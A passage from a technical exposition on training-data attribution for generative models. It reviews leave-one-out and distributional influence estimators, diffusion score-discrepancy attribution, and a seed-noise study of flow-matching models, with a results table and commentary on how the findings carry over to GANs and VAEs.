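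The local solution is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled or corrupted images. It is less useful to someone who must delete a photograph and retrain, because the new model may not stay close to the old one. A GAN has no single loss to put into the formula, so it would need its own version of the local question.

### What later estimators changed

Deng and colleagues describe a line of work from 2024 and 2025 that, like the earlier method of Hara and colleagues, estimates the effect of leaving one example out of a specific training run. The stated target is the result of retraining without that example under identical randomness. These estimators need neither a convex loss nor a converged model, which removes the main sources of mismatch in the fragility debate, but their scores apply only to that specific run.

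In 2025, Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead made the distribution of results over training runs the target. Under this definition, an image can be influential without changing the average result. Suppose a GAN trained with an image always gets an inception score of 8, while without it half of the runs get 7 and half get 9. The image's average influence is zero, but removing it raises the chance of a score of 7 from zero to one half.

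Other work has changed the quantity $f$. For diffusion models, *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* measures how far removing an image shifts the model's score, the vector field that guides denoising, instead of how far it shifts the loss. The influence of $x_i$ on a generated image is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|s_\theta(\hat x_\sigma) - s_{\theta_{-i}}(\hat x_\sigma)\big\|^2,$$

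averaged over noisy versions $\hat x_\sigma$ of that image. This is closer to what people want to know about a generated image. In retraining tests on three datasets, the resulting estimator matched or outperformed earlier methods.

A squared distance has no sign, so it can't separate proponents from opponents. Seed noise also never averages out of it, because two models trained on the same data with different seeds have different scores. With the earlier values of $d = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ for one coordinate of the score, the expected squared difference is 0.0201 after removing the image and 0.0200 without removing anything. The estimator avoids this noise because it uses a single trained model, but anyone measuring $\tau$ by retraining would have to subtract the noise's contribution.

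### Seed noise in flow-matching models

Briq, Fried and colleagues (2026) measured how much true influence varies between random seeds in *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models*. A flow-matching model resembles a diffusion model, but learns the velocity that carries random noise along a path to an image. The researchers divided about 28,000 celebrity faces into 12 clusters, using features from the image network DINOv2. For each cluster, they retrained the model without it five times, using a different seed each time.

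Each retrained model generated its own version of 512 faces from the same noise the original model had used. For each face, the cluster whose removal moved the result farthest from the original counted as the most influential. Two seeds gave the same top cluster for only 25% of the faces, compared with 8.3% by chance, and their rankings of all 12 clusters had a correlation of about 0.15.

The table shows how well several methods predicted the results of a single seed and the average results of five seeds. Each similarity method compares the generated face with the centre of each cluster.

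| Method | Top cluster correct, one seed | Top cluster correct, five seeds | Rank correlation, one seed | Rank correlation, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient similarity | 25.0% | 33.3% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| CLIP similarity | 27.9% | 42.9% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Closed-form weights | 29.5% | 48.4% | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| DINOv2 similarity | 32.2% | 51.6% | 0.22 | 0.37 |

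The closed-form method uses the formula for the ideal velocity, which is a weighted average over the training images. At time $t$, the weight of image $x_i$ is its share of a kernel density estimate with kernels of width $1-t$ centred on the points $t x_i$. The method adds up each cluster's weights along the path the trained model took. Simple DINOv2 similarity did about as well without using the model.

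All the methods scored higher when the comparison used five seeds, although their predictions had not changed. Most of the improvement comes from averaging out noise. If single-seed rankings correlate with each other at 0.15 and their errors are independent, a method that perfectly predicted the average ranking over infinitely many seeds would score only about $\sqrt{0.15} = 0.39$ against one seed and 0.68 against a five-seed average. Moving to five seeds should therefore multiply each correlation by about 1.8, which would take DINOv2 similarity from 0.22 to 0.39, close to the measured 0.37. The measured ranking would need about 24 seeds per cluster to correlate at 0.9 with the infinite-seed average.

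The distances also lack a baseline. With five seeds, removing a random cluster moved the generated face by 0.58 on average, and removing the most influential cluster moved it by 0.72. Briq and colleagues do not report how far retraining on all the data moves a face, so some of the 0.58 may not come from the missing images.

In a second experiment, the flow-matching model worked in the latent space of a VAE. Distances between VAE codes picked the right cluster for only 18.8% of 128 faces, compared with 34.4% for DINOv2 similarity. Briq and colleagues suggest that a VAE arranges its codes for accurate reconstruction, which makes distances between them less meaningful. But the comparison favours DINOv2, because DINOv2 features defined the clusters, which may not be compact in the VAE's latent space. DINOv2 similarity did slightly better than CLIP similarity even on clusters defined by CLIP,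 but no test used clusters defined by the VAE.

### How far this carries over to GANs and VAEs

Noise from the random seed is probably a bigger problem when tracing a GAN's images to its training data, because the same latent code can produce different images in separately trained GANs. Likelihood bounds and evaluation metrics avoid that problem but still vary between runs. The influence of a single image is also much harder to measure than that of these clusters, which contained about 2,300 faces each.

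Feature similarity did well enough that any influence method for GANs or VAEs should have to beat it. It may not work as well for these models, because the ideal velocity in flow matching depends directly on distances to training images and a GAN's generator has no such formula. The weak result for VAE codes is a reason to distrust influence estimates based on latent distances, including the inverse-distance scores of Crabbé and van der Schaar. But the VAE in this study only compressed images for another generator, and a small VAE trained on digits may arrange its codes differently.

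Testing this directly on a small VAE would be feasible. Leaving out each of 12 clusters in turn, with 24 seeds per cluster, would take 288 training runs, about three times as many as van den Burg and Williams used for each of their memorization experiments.
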